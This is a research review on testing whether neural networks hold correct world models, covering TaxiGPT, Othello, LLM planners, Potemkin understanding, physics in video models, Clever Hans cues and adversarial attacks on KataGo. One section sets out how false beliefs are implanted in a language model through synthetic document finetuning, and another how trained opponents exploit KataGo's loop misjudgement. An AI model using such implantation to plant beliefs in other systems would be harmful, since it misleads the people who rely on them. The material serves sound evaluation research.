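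Many of these slips do no harm. If the network mistakes a corner where only north and east are legal for another corner with the same legal turns, whichever turn it picks will be legal. TaxiGPT is more likely to make this kind of mistake than a worse one, because the features for intersections with the same legal turns tend to overlap more. For 61 per cent of intersections, the nearest feature belongs to an intersection with the same set of legal turns. The record of earlier positions then helps the network to correct itself, which it does within five moves about two-thirds of the time. A slip that lasts longer is more likely to do harm, because the two corners lead to different places.

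This also changes how to interpret the earlier finding that networks group Othello boards by their legal next moves, because TaxiGPT also groups intersections by their legal next moves and can still distinguish nearly all of them.

Beckmann and colleagues sorted 1,681 illegal turns by what the position signal looked like just before each one. They then cleared the stray activity and measured how much of the probability of an illegal turn this removed.

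| Just before the illegal turn | Share of illegal turns | Illegal probability removed by clearing stray activity |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong intersection with an overlapping feature reads strongest | 25% | 80% |
| The true intersection reads strongest, but wrong ones still influence the turn | 24% | 90% |
| The signal is so weak that a nearly unrelated intersection reads strongest | 29% | 63% |
| The network is inclined to stop, and its position signal is noisy | 16% | 74% |

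Most of the other failures occurred when sampling happened to pick a turn to which the network gave almost no probability. The preprint's abstract attributes the failures to interference between overlapping features, but this seems a little too simple, because in the largest group the wrong feature hardly overlaps with the true one. A safer explanation is that the position signal becomes weak and noisy, and overlap makes this worse.

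The signal is weakest when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. These moments make up 0.1 per cent of rides like those in training but 5.4 per cent of the test rides, where they account for 57 per cent of illegal turns. Training would have done little to correct the error because it so rarely affected the training rides.

A correlation between weak signals and illegal turns would not establish the cause, so the researchers also produced the failure on purpose. At 400 moments when the network was working well, they pushed its activity towards a wrong intersection that was already slightly active. At the highest strength, the network's next turn was illegal in 48 per cent of cases, and it was always legal at the intersection they had pushed towards. This is strong evidence that confusion about position can cause such errors, while the evidence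 that it usually does is in the table above.

### Repairs and control edits

If a system has a good map but loses track of its position, supplying the correct position should help. Beckmann and colleagues supplied this by adding the true intersection's feature at layer 11 after every move.

| Test | Untouched | With the position signal strengthened | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
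| Rides without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Success under detours | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The improvement shows that the rest of the network can use a correct position, which would be surprising if its map were badly wrong. The repair works only as an experiment, because the researchers had to supply the true position themselves.

Most of the shortfall on detours and compression remains, and it could have several causes. In some detour failures the network made no illegal turn but stopped in the wrong place, which happened on 10.7 per cent of rides. An edit at one layer may also be too weak to correct the signal fully, or part of the map may be false. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these causes.

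The effect of a correct repair can also fade. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that predict the coming frames of simple games and feed each prediction back in. In one of these networks, replacing the internal activity at one step with the activity that the real image would have produced raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2 to 96.4 per cent. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0 per cent, against 61.3 per cent without the repair. A tester who looked only at the later frame might have concluded that the repair had missed the fault.

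Controls of equal size are necessary because any large push may change what a network does. When TaxiGPT was pushed towards wrong intersections, a push of the same size in a random direction still produced illegal turns in 12 per cent of cases, so the targeted push's 48 per cent should be compared with 12 per cent rather than zero. Repairs need the same check, since a random push might suppress illegal turns by accident. On detours, random edits removed at most 9 per cent of the probability of illegal turns, and the real repairs removed more in every group. However, the continuous strengthening in the last table is compared with the untouched network, not with an equally large random edit.

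A correction can also fail because it is too small. To check for this, Yao and colleagues took their reference correction, which had the right direction, and shrank it to the size of the corrections that other methods had produced. If the shrunken version works, the other method's correction had the wrong direction. If it fails too, the other method's correction was probably too small to help.

### What the re-analysis leaves standing

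Beckmann and colleagues dispute the inference from Vafa and colleagues' measurements to an incoherent map, but the measurements still hold. The random-walks network does give different answers after equivalent histories, and a turn where there is no street is a failure for the passenger even if the network's map is accurate.

They dispute it only for networks trained on random walks. The random-walk network scored 99.6 per cent on the measure, while the network trained on shortest paths scored 12.7 per cent and the one trained on noisy shortest paths scored 17.1. The street probes for these last two were right 23.5 and 12.2 per cent of the time, respectively. Yet the shortest-paths network nearly always finds the shortest route. It has a working goal compass, which, combined with habits about particular streets, might explain much of its success on efficient routes.

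These results still don't show that the network's map is *wrong*. The 12.7 per cent comes from the method based on averages, and the linear probe recovered the taxi's position from the same network far more accurately. So the network has much of the information, but in a form that the averages miss and the editing test could rarely use. The low street scores are also hard to interpret, because at intersections left out of the fitting, probes could identify even the taxi's *current* position only half the time. The network could have a false map, a patchy one or a set of habits.

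Comparing networks gives some further support for the distinction between having a map and keeping one's place on it. Two smaller random-walks networks scored about the same as the large one on most internal measures, but one lost its place a third as often and the other a sixth as often. Both had also trained on six times as many tokens, so their smaller size may not explain the difference.

All this evidence comes from one recent preprint about one small world, in which the researchers knew the correct answer at every step. The method also requires a list of all the states. The code is public, so others can check the results, but Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have responded yet.

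### Othello: one board, many rules

Few researchers now doubt that the Othello network trained on random games represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves. Researchers disagree about how it computes the board. It may have learned the game's rules in some compact form, or it may have a "bag of heuristics", hundreds of separate rules that each cover a few squares.

Singh and colleagues give an example of such a rule, which an earlier team found in a single unit of the network. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the unit marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. The rule doesn't depend on whose discs were on B4 and C4, so it must sometimes be wrong, and other rules then have to compensate.

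To find out how common such units are, Singh and colleagues tried to predict each unit's activity from the board with a short series of yes-or-no questions. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 units in layer 5. They then switched off the units associated with one pattern, such as a diagonal line that makes a certain move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of positions where that pattern made the move legal, and in 0.76 per cent of positions where a different pattern did.

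The tenfold difference is good evidence that these units work as described. But in more than nine cases out of ten, the move kept at least 1 per cent of its probability, so the units are only part of the mechanism. Singh and colleagues draw the same conclusion and note that another team found disc-flipping circuits that do not follow such rules.

A transformer's design makes a patchwork of rules fairly natural. Information passes from lower layers to higher ones, so if the board after move 20 is complete only at layer 5, the first layers cannot use it when they process move 21. They have to start again from the moves and partly computed boards, which may not allow anything more accurate than rules that are usually right.

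The two readings conflict less than they appear to. Heuristics, as this report uses the term, have no shared model, but the Othello rules contribute to a single internal board, and editing that board changes the network's moves. The network seems to have one model of the state and many local rules for how moves change it. An error may therefore affect only one pattern on one square. A network that flips a diagonal correctly in one corner may get the corresponding diagonal wrong in another, so testers have to check each one.

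For the network trained on championship games, the evidence is weaker. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, argue from its poor results under detours that near-perfect board decoding can coexist with memorised move sequences. That is plausible, but researchers would need to edit this network's internal board to show whether it uses the board at all. The paper's own experiments concern the network trained on random games. Linear probes could identify whether a move in that network's input was legal and, if not, which rule it broke. Cao and colleagues also tried to detect illegal moves without labelled examples, by measuring how far the network's activity shifts between moves. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher than a legal one about 68 per cent of the time. Such a detector could help researchers decide where to look for a failure, but the paper leaves the question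 of cause to later work.

### Planners that seem to know more than they use

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) examined a larger and less specialised system, the 9-billion-parameter language model Gemma 2. They trained copies of it to write plans for Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in which a robot arm stacks blocks in a required order, and Logistics, another in which aeroplanes deliver packages. Some copies learned from random sequences of valid actions, some from random sequences that never returned to an earlier state, and some from optimal plans. Nearly all the plans the copies wrote for new problems of the usual size were valid and reached the goal.

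The researchers stopped each plan at a random point and listed every possible next action. They fitted linear probes to see whether the model's activity distinguished valid actions from invalid ones, and they checked whether the model gave every valid action a higher probability than every invalid one. The probes were almost perfect for all the copies, but the probabilities separated valid from invalid actions less reliably.

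| Training plans | Blocksworld: all valid actions ranked first | Logistics: all valid actions ranked first | Goal reached with six blocks (training had at most five) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% | 82% | 0% |
| Random, no repeated states | 36% | 33% | 53% |
| Optimal | 9% | 4% | 59% |

The way the models trained on optimal plans rank actions is weak evidence of which actions they treat as valid. These models gave almost all the probability to the single action they chose, and training had given them no reason to put the remaining actions in any order. The ranking therefore isn't enough to conclude that they have a correct model of the puzzle and use it badly.

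The other reason is timing. The probes use activity averaged over all the words of an action, including the last, but the model has to assign a probability to each word *before* processing it. The model may not represent "unstack block 1 from block 2" as invalid until it has processed the whole phrase, which is too late to affect the choice. A probe fitted to the activity just before the action begins would show whether the information is available in time.

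The probes for individual facts detected perfectly whether the arm was empty but were poor at identifying which block was on which. The model may still encode how the blocks are stacked, because an action that lifts block 1 off block 2 is valid only if block 1 is on block 2, and the probes for validity did very well. The model might look up such a relation only when an action depends on it. Emami and colleagues suggest another explanation, that some facts are so rarely true that the probes had few positive examples to learn from.

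The results in the last column of the table resemble those of TaxiGPT without its compass. With six blocks, the models trained on random plans still wrote valid plans 72 per cent of the time, but none of these plans reached the goal. The probes for validity still worked on these larger puzzles, so the models evidently did not lack information about which actions are allowed. Emami and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the models use what the probes found. The equivalent of the position edit would be to change the activity that encodes "the arm is empty" to "the arm is holding a block", and see whether the model stops producing actions that pick up another.

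## Testing large models whose domain cannot be fully written down

Nobody can list every state of a conversation, a photograph or a video, so a tester cannot compare a large language, image or video model with a complete set of rules. It is still easy to check single answers, such as whether two words rhyme or whether a cube will slide down a slope with known friction. It is harder to find out from such cases why a system got one wrong.

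### Asking for the same knowledge in several forms

Exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and the poem wrong, so a single question reveals a good deal. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same exam may reveal little about a language model, which may go wrong in ways that people don't.

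"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an *interpretation* of a concept as a function that classifies each relevant text as a valid or invalid use of the concept. Each concept has only one correct interpretation. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only with the correct interpretation. A language model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers all the keystone questions correctly but has an incorrect interpretation.

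The main experiment used a definition as the keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven language models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. They then had to use the concepts in three ways. The table covers only the concepts that each model had defined correctly.

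| Task | Published failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify: say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | About 27% |
| Generate: write an example under extra constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit: change an example so that it fits, or stops fitting | 0.40 | 40% |

The two figures for classification differ because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the share of wrong answers on that task, so that pure guessing would score 1. Their paper in the conference proceedings gives the overall classification rate as 0.44, but the seven models' rates average 0.55 there too.

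In one example of this failure, GPT-4o correctly explained that the first line rhymes with the third in an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then completed a verse whose first line ended in "out" by ending the third with "soft". When asked, it correctly said that the two words do not rhyme. If GPT-4o had a false belief about ABAB, its explanation would have been wrong too. Either it had the right knowledge and failed to use it while writing, or it had separate heuristics for explaining, writing and judging rhymes.

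To see how common such contradictions were, the researchers had each model write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a fresh query whether the text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32 per cent of cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30 per cent, and the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini in only about 2 per cent.

The reasoning models did much worse on a further test. After answering an exam question correctly, a model wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. It also wrote slightly wrong answers and graded those, to catch graders that approve of everything. o3-mini's grades were wrong about a third of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues treat the results as a lower bound on misunderstanding, but careless grading could explain much of them. If half of the answers were deliberately wrong, a grader that accepted every correct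 answer and missed two-thirds of the wrong ones would also be wrong a third of the time.

The blog post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* complains that doubling the rates during scoring makes them look worse, but it then halves all three columns, although only the classification rate had been doubled. Its more serious objection is that the study has no human baseline. Students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, so people may show some of the same gap. The post also mocks the use of Reddit posts as test items for psychological biases. Three hired psychologists decided by majority vote whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a bias such as "naive cynicism", so a model that disagrees with two of them is not clearly wrong.

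Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the objection that one correct definition is too little evidence that a model has a concept. They also tried requiring several correct classifications, and found that this helped only modestly. But their measure of success was strict, because the model then had to answer all ten further questions correctly. A system that is right 93 per cent of the time on each question would pass less than half the time.

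A model may also accept a false definition of a term it understands. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports 78 cases in which two reasoning models accepted a falsified definition that at least one simpler model rejected. One definition described spare parts that stay idle "until a failure occurs", leaving out that the failure must be in a primary part. The paper suggests that the reasoning models filled in the missing words from background knowledge. Accepting a definition with this kind of omission is therefore weak evidence of a wrong internal model, and a false definition used in a test should contradict the true one rather than just leave something out.

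Asking the same question in several forms is the best way to distinguish a wrong model from the other diagnoses. If one false rule, such as five-eight-five, predicts the errors in every form, the system probably has a wrong model. Contradictory answers suggest either heuristics or a correct model used badly, and telling these two apart requires further help.

*CORE* (2025) asked models that had failed a mathematics exercise to describe the concept behind it, and most of the time they could. This doesn't show that they understood the concept, because a model may recite a theorem from memory without being able to use it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) is more informative. It compares questions about what someone in a story knows with questions about how that person will behave. On one set of stories, models did 21 to 72 percentage points worse on the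 questions about behaviour. Part of the gap closed when the researchers put worked examples in the prompt, without changing the models' settings. If examples from *other* stories are enough, the system probably had the relevant knowledge and failed to apply it, but if only further training helps, the training may have supplied the knowledge.

The failure rates above describe models that are now one or two generations old, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the Potemkin tests on the frontier models of 2026. The researchers interviewed that year for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* all accepted that negative findings, especially about small open models, may not hold for the newest systems.

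### Comparing what a system writes with what it shows

Some models produce more than one kind of output, and the outputs can disagree, much as people may misjudge how a ball falls and still catch it. In *One Model, Two Physical Stories*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested Cosmos3-Super, a 2026 NVIDIA model that answers questions in text and generates video. They varied one physical quantity in each of four simple scenes, which gave 20 settings.

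For the video test, they supplied a starting picture and a description that included the quantity but not the outcome. They generated eight clips per setting from different random seeds, tracked the object, and measured its movement in multiples of its own width. A measured distance counted as correct if it was within 25 per cent of the true value or within half a width of it, whichever was larger. On the incline, the cube only had to slide or stay still as it should.

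| Scene | What varied | Correct outcome | Correct clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dropped ball bounces | Bounciness *e* (5 settings) | Rebounds to *e*² times the drop height | 1 of 24 |
| A cube rests on a 25° ramp | Friction μ (6 settings) | Slides if μ is below tan 25°, or 0.466 | 0 of 24 where it should slide, 24 of 24 where it should stay |
| A pushed cube slides on a table | Launch speed *v* (5 settings) | Stops after *v*²/(2μ*g*) | 2 of 40 |
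| A pendulum swings | Length *L* (4 settings) | Swings further if longer | 0 of 32 |

The bounce row leaves out settings where the rebound was too small to measure. In text, the model answered all 22 questions about the scenes correctly, including two that reworded a pendulum question.

The evidence on text is less reliable for the pushed cube than for the other scenes. Zollicoffer and colleagues give launch speeds of 0.6 to 1.8 metres per second in one place and 1.5 to 5 in another. They also quote 31.9 widths as a correct text answer at 5 metres per second, but a cube launched at that speed would slide about 71 widths before stopping. The paper mentions a projectile scene elsewhere, so some of the text questions may have been about a thrown object.

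The researchers next added correct physics to the prompt in stages, first what happens, then how far the object moves, then where it should be at particular times. On the ramp with μ = 0.2, the cube should slide. It slid in none of the eight clips when the prompt left out the outcome, and in none when the prompt included only the outcome. It slid in three clips when the distance was added, and in six when the times were added too.

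The other scenes improved little. Most bounces became corrupted, for instance because the ball vanished. The prompt could influence whether something moved, but gave little control over how far. The pushed cube still slid about 10 widths whatever the prompt stated, and when the prompt specified a pendulum swing of 4 widths, the typical swing was 7. When the prompt falsely stated that the pendulum "remains hanging", the model produced a swing in only three of eight clips, compared with six or seven under correct descriptions.

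The disagreement shows that the system has correct knowledge that its videos don't reflect. This is plausible because text and video run through largely separate parts of the network, which each have 31.2 billion parameters of their own and share only 1.6 billion. The video part can read the internal activity of the text part, but the researchers did not establish where the quantitative information gets lost.

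Varying a quantity helps show whether the video part has a wrong model, a coarse one or none, which comparing outputs cannot show by itself. When the launch speed triples, the correct sliding distance grows ninefold. A video generator that wrongly treated distance as proportional to speed, for example, would make it grow threefold. The distance stayed at 10 widths, which suggests that the generator ignores the stated speed. A smaller version of the model ignored it too, though its cube slid only about 1.5 widths. On the ramp, the smaller version showed the cube sliding at both low and high friction, whereas the larger one always showed it staying still. Each version seems to repeat one outcome regardless of friction rather than follow a false law of friction.

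Another possibility is that the video part may have learned how slippery surfaces behave but not what "μ = 0.2" means, since ordinary footage seldom comes with a friction coefficient. Showing the cube on ice and then on sandpaper would test this. If the cube slid on the ice and stayed on the sandpaper, the generator would have at least a rough model of friction that it cannot connect to the number.

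Testers can also compare a language model's written reasoning with its answer, but agreement between the two proves little. In a 2025 study of open reasoning models, described in Quanta Magazine, 30 to 60 per cent of the written steps had hardly any effect on the answer. Before blaming a false step for a wrong answer, testers should correct the step and see whether the answer changes.

### Correct answers from an irrelevant cue

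In the cases so far, wrong answers revealed the problem, but a system can also give right answers for a bad reason, like Clever Hans, the horse who seemed to do sums but was reading his master's behaviour. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) discusses the well-known case of a network that recognised photographs of horses partly by a watermark. The skin-lesion system that relied on doctors' ink marks made the same kind of mistake.

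Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues show in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) that the problem can start before anyone trains a system for a particular diagnosis. They studied PubMedCLIP, a network that learned from a large collection of medical images and captions, and used what it had learned to build a detector of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The journal version of the paper is titled *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

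Like many developers early in the pandemic, they had few X-rays of infected patients. They combined 535 images from a public COVID collection, some positive and some negative, with 2,597 older negative images from the US National Institutes of Health. The detector's accuracy, averaged over positive and negative cases, was 88.6 per cent. Splitting the results by source showed that it was right about every older image but raised a false alarm on 40 per cent of the negative images from the COVID collection. The test set had 25 such images, so there were ten false alarms, only 14 per cent of all 70 negatives.

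To find the cause, the researchers used a method called BiLRP to examine why PubMedCLIP treated two X-rays as similar. The network turns each image into a list of numbers. To compare two images, it multiplies their corresponding numbers and adds the products. BiLRP works back through the layers and divides this total among pairs of patches, one from each image. When both patients were infected, much of the similarity came from text printed on both X-rays. Images from the same collection tend to carry similar annotations whether or not the patient is ill, which would explain the false alarms.

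A picture can show where a similarity comes from, but changing the cue is a better test of whether it affects the answer. Kauffmann and colleagues tested CLIP, a general image model from 2021, this way on photographs of eight kinds of truck. CLIP recognised garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner of the picture. When the researchers put the logo on every photograph, so that it no longer distinguished garbage trucks, accuracy fell from 85.0 to 80.5 per cent. They then removed the groups of units in an early layer that responded most strongly to text. Accuracy rose to 85.0 per cent with the logo on every photograph and was 85.2 per cent on the original photographs.

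A person may not be able to see the cue. In factory inspection, a simple detector that looked for unusual images relied partly on very fine detail unrelated to defects. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smoothed out this detail, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent. Blurring the images before detection removed nearly all of the loss in performance.

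Removing a cue helps to distinguish a system that relies on heuristics from one that has a correct model but uses it badly. If accuracy falls towards chance, the system had little other information to use. If accuracy recovers, as it did with the trucks, the system also had relevant information that the cue kept it from using. That information could be a full model, a coarse one or another shortcut, so anyone who finds one irrelevant cue should remove it and search again.

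These image models are several years old, and the evidence for newer systems is less direct. Quanta Magazine cites work from the Santa Fe Institute in which reasoning models solved visual puzzles through "surface-level 'shortcuts'". The puzzles had been designed with some care to require abstraction, so careful design does not guarantee that a test excludes such shortcuts.

### Planting errors to calibrate a test

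With all these methods, a tester rarely knows how often the test would miss a real error or raise a false alarm. The best way to find out is to run the test on systems with planted errors.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of implanting false claims in Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The most successful method was *synthetic document finetuning*. The researchers first described a world in which a false claim is true, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Another language model then wrote textbooks, news articles and other documents set in that world. The researchers trained Llama further on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages kept Llama from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations.

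The researchers measured how deeply the model had absorbed a claim in three ways. They tested *generality* with tasks that depend on the claim without mentioning it, such as programming a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They tested *robustness* by telling the model that its training had included something false, asking it to criticise a text containing the claim, or having another model argue against the claim for four turns. They tested *internal representation* by using linear probes to check whether the model's internal activity for the claim resembled its activity for true statements.

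Generality matters most for distinguishing a wrong internal model from a memorised sentence. Learning only to repeat "450°F" should not change a system's estimate of how long ovens last. Many of the planted claims did affect answers to such indirect questions, and also persisted when challenged. In a separate experiment with the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

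Training instilled false claims more easily when they were plausible. Models readily adopted invented recent events and many subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself with methane from the air. Claims that contradict basic knowledge were harder to instil. After training on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used this law to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. A tester who used only one of these tasks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the model would behave on the other.

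Putting a false claim in the prompt is a poor substitute for training. Prompted models used the claim in many tasks, and ordinary probes classified it as true, but the models often abandoned it when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to accept claims in the prompt. They did better than models without this training given the same prompt, but still abandoned the claims when challenged repeatedly.

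Here is how planted errors can calibrate a test. Suppose a developer makes 40 copies of a system with a planted false claim and 40 with a planted true one, and the test flags 30 of the false claims and 4 of the true ones. It detects a share *d* = 0.75 of errors and misses 25 per cent, and its false-alarm rate is *a* = 0.10. The developer then tests 200 claims that the original system makes, and the test flags 46. The estimated number of real errors is

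*n* = (46 − 200*a*)/(*d* − *a*) = (46 − 20)/0.65 = 40.

So about 30 of the 46 flags should be real errors and 16 false alarms, while another 10 errors go undetected.

The estimate depends on the accuracy of *d*. With 40 planted errors, chance alone means *d* could be anywhere between about 0.60 and 0.86. If the system's natural errors are harder to detect than planted ones, with a *d* of 0.5, the same 46 flags imply 65 real errors instead of 40. The developer should also confirm that the system learned each planted claim. If it never learned 10 of the 40 false claims, and those were the 10 that the test passed, then the test detected all 30 errors that were actually present.

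Slocum and colleagues found good reason to worry that natural errors are harder to detect. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained a stricter probe to find any consistent difference between falsehoods and truths. The probe caught most of the false claims, but it missed every invented event from after the model's original training data ended and three of the five from before. If each of the four categories contained five claims, it missed 8 of 20, all of them among the most plausible. An error that a system picked up by itself may well fit everything else it has learned, so an average detection rate that includes absurd claims would be too optimistic for such errors.

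The planted true claims are needed because planting can leave traces of its own, and without these controls a test could appear to find errors when it was only detecting synthetic text. Slocum and colleagues noticed that their synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and suspected that the probe partly relied on this. When they left the planted true claims out of the probe's training, some of the false claims became easier to detect.

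Their planted claims were mostly isolated facts, and the models dated from 2024 and 2025. Calibrating a test of the four diagnoses would require planting more than one kind of fault. For instance, a developer could train one copy of a model on documents in which every haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, and train another to write such haiku while still defining the form correctly. A good test would trace all the first copy's errors to one false rule, and would show that the second copy's haiku conflict with its definition. If the test gave both copies the same diagnosis, there would be little reason to trust its diagnosis of a system with an unknown fault.

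## Deciding whether an error matters and checking a repair

A wrong model is not always worth repairing. Repairs cost money and can introduce new errors, while the original error may do little harm. The decision depends on how often the system is likely to meet cases where the error changes its behaviour, how much harm each case would do, and whether someone could cause such cases deliberately.

Suppose a system handles *N* cases a year, a share *f* of them are distinguishing cases, and each of these costs *c* on average. Accidental failures then cost *N* × *f* × *c* a year. If people also make *A* deliberate attempts a year to exploit the error and a share *s* of them succeed, the successful attempts add *A* × *s* × *c* a year.

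One example comes from Go, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Strong Go programs misjudge one formation, a large closed loop of connected stones. David Wu, who created the open-source Go program KataGo, guessed in a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that loops that cause this error occur naturally in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games.

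If a club uses such a program to review 10,000 games a year, at most about 10 will contain a troublesome loop. If correcting each bad review takes £5 worth of a teacher's time, the error costs the club at most about £50 a year. A website where people play 10,000 games a year against the same program, and win £100 if they beat it, would lose at most about £1,000 a year to accidental loops. But *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that a Go expert among the researchers who discovered the weakness won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. If people who know how to create loops deliberately play 200 of the website's games and win 180, they cost it £18,000. A £5,000 repair would therefore be worthwhile for the website but not for the club.

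Records of past use help estimate *f*. If *n* recorded cases contain no distinguishing case, *f* is probably below 3/*n* (with 95 per cent confidence), so 3,000 games without a loop are still compatible with an *f* of one in a thousand. Past records are much less useful for estimating *A*. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the loop before they published it. Other people then used it to beat several programs.

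The average harm can also be low even when a rare failure would be disastrous. If a single failure could kill someone, the probability of at least one failure in a year matters more than the average. That probability is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*N*</sup>, or nearly 10 per cent when *f* is one in 100,000 and *N* is 10,000.

### How opponents beat KataGo

In Go, a group of connected stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point. Players call these points *liberties*, and a player captures a group by filling all of them. KataGo learned the game by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then looks at possible continuations. The number of *visits* measures how much KataGo searches before each move.

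Wang and colleagues trained opponents against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its settings. Their first opponent won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. The researchers blocked this with a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass, and the opponent then lost all 1,000 games. The rule made KataGo slightly weaker. Without search, it won 456 of 1,000 games against the version that lacked the rule.

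Researchers then trained another opponent against the version of KataGo protected by the passing rule. This opponent learned to get KataGo to build a loop around a small group of the opponent's stones, and then to capture the whole loop. It also beat the version of KataGo without the passing rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
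| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo, with 4,096 visits per move, is already much stronger than the best human players. A search of ten million visits takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so more search is not a practical remedy. The opponent trained to beat KataGo loses to amateurs, and its training took about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's.

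Two other superhuman programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the opponent won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but far higher than such a weak player could achieve by ordinary play.

### What the programs misrepresent

In games it loses through the capture of a loop of its stones, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This confidence suggests that its model wrongly represents the loop as safe, rather than being too coarse to determine whether it is safe.

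Wu's explanation is that the network counts liberties by passing messages along a group. Each stone adds its own liberties to the number it receives from one neighbour and passes the total to the next. On an open chain with four liberties, the count is four at the far end. If the ends join, the count can go round a second time and reach eight. The network would then treat a loop in serious danger as safe.

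Tests on edited positions support part of this account. Wu found that breaking the loop removes the misjudgement, even if the group inside remains surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differ by a single stone, which closes the loop in one of them. The activity was similar at layer 25, but a few sets of units differed strongly at layer 26.

The evidence shows that the closed loop matters, but not that the network miscounts liberties. It might miscount eyes, the enclosed empty points that make a group safe once it has two of them. Or it might only have a heuristic for judging safety that fails on loops. Wu put his confidence in the general explanation at over 70 per cent. It would help if researchers changed the units at layer 26 as if the loop were broken and checked whether KataGo's estimate of its chances falls. An equally large change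 to other units should not change the estimate.

Wu also blamed KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer mostly passes information between neighbouring points, because this favours step-by-step counting. Later work made that part of the explanation less likely. There is better evidence for the other part, that loops are too rare in self-play for training to correct the error. When KataGo's developers started a few tenths of a per cent of training games from positions with loops, its evaluations of many such positions changed dramatically within two months.

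### Repairs that new opponents defeated

By May 2023, this extra training had produced a KataGo network that lost none of 50 games to the original opponent while using only 32 visits. By the 3/*n* rule, that limits the failure rate to about 6 per cent, but only against that opponent. After Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further, it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by exploiting a loop.

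In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three more thorough repairs. The first was KataGo's own continued and expanded training on loop positions. The second was nine rounds of training the program to beat the latest opponent, then training the opponent to beat the improved program. The third was a new Go program trained from scratch with a transformer in place of the convolutional network. The table also includes a result from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research.

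| Repair | New opponent's win rate | Program's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on loop positions, December 2023 network | 65% | 4,096 |
| Same network and opponent | 27% | 65,536 |
| Training on more loop positions, May 2024 network | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, final opponent | 42% | 65,536 |
| Same program, separately trained opponent | 81% | 512 |
| Transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

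All these opponents exploited loops, which differed in size, shape or the stones inside them. Humans find the variants about equally easy to handle, but the programs evidently had not learned what the variants have in common. The transformer also misjudged loops, so convolution cannot be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play contributes, because training a program only against copies of itself gives it little incentive to explore such positions.

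The repairs did make attacks harder. The separately trained opponent in the fifth row won only 4 per cent of games once the program used 4,096 visits. But its training took less than 5 per cent as much computation as the program's, and the final opponent of the nine rounds took 26 per cent. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining convolution with a transformer judged loops better than a purely convolutional one. Tseng and colleagues describe the combined network as more robust but still vulnerable.

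They also found a failure unrelated to loops. In the "gift attack", the December 2023 network needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture, because a rule forbids repeating earlier positions. The opponent won 91 per cent of games this way at 512 visits, but far fewer with more search. This doesn't show that the repair caused the failure; testing that would require trying the attack on a network from before the repair.

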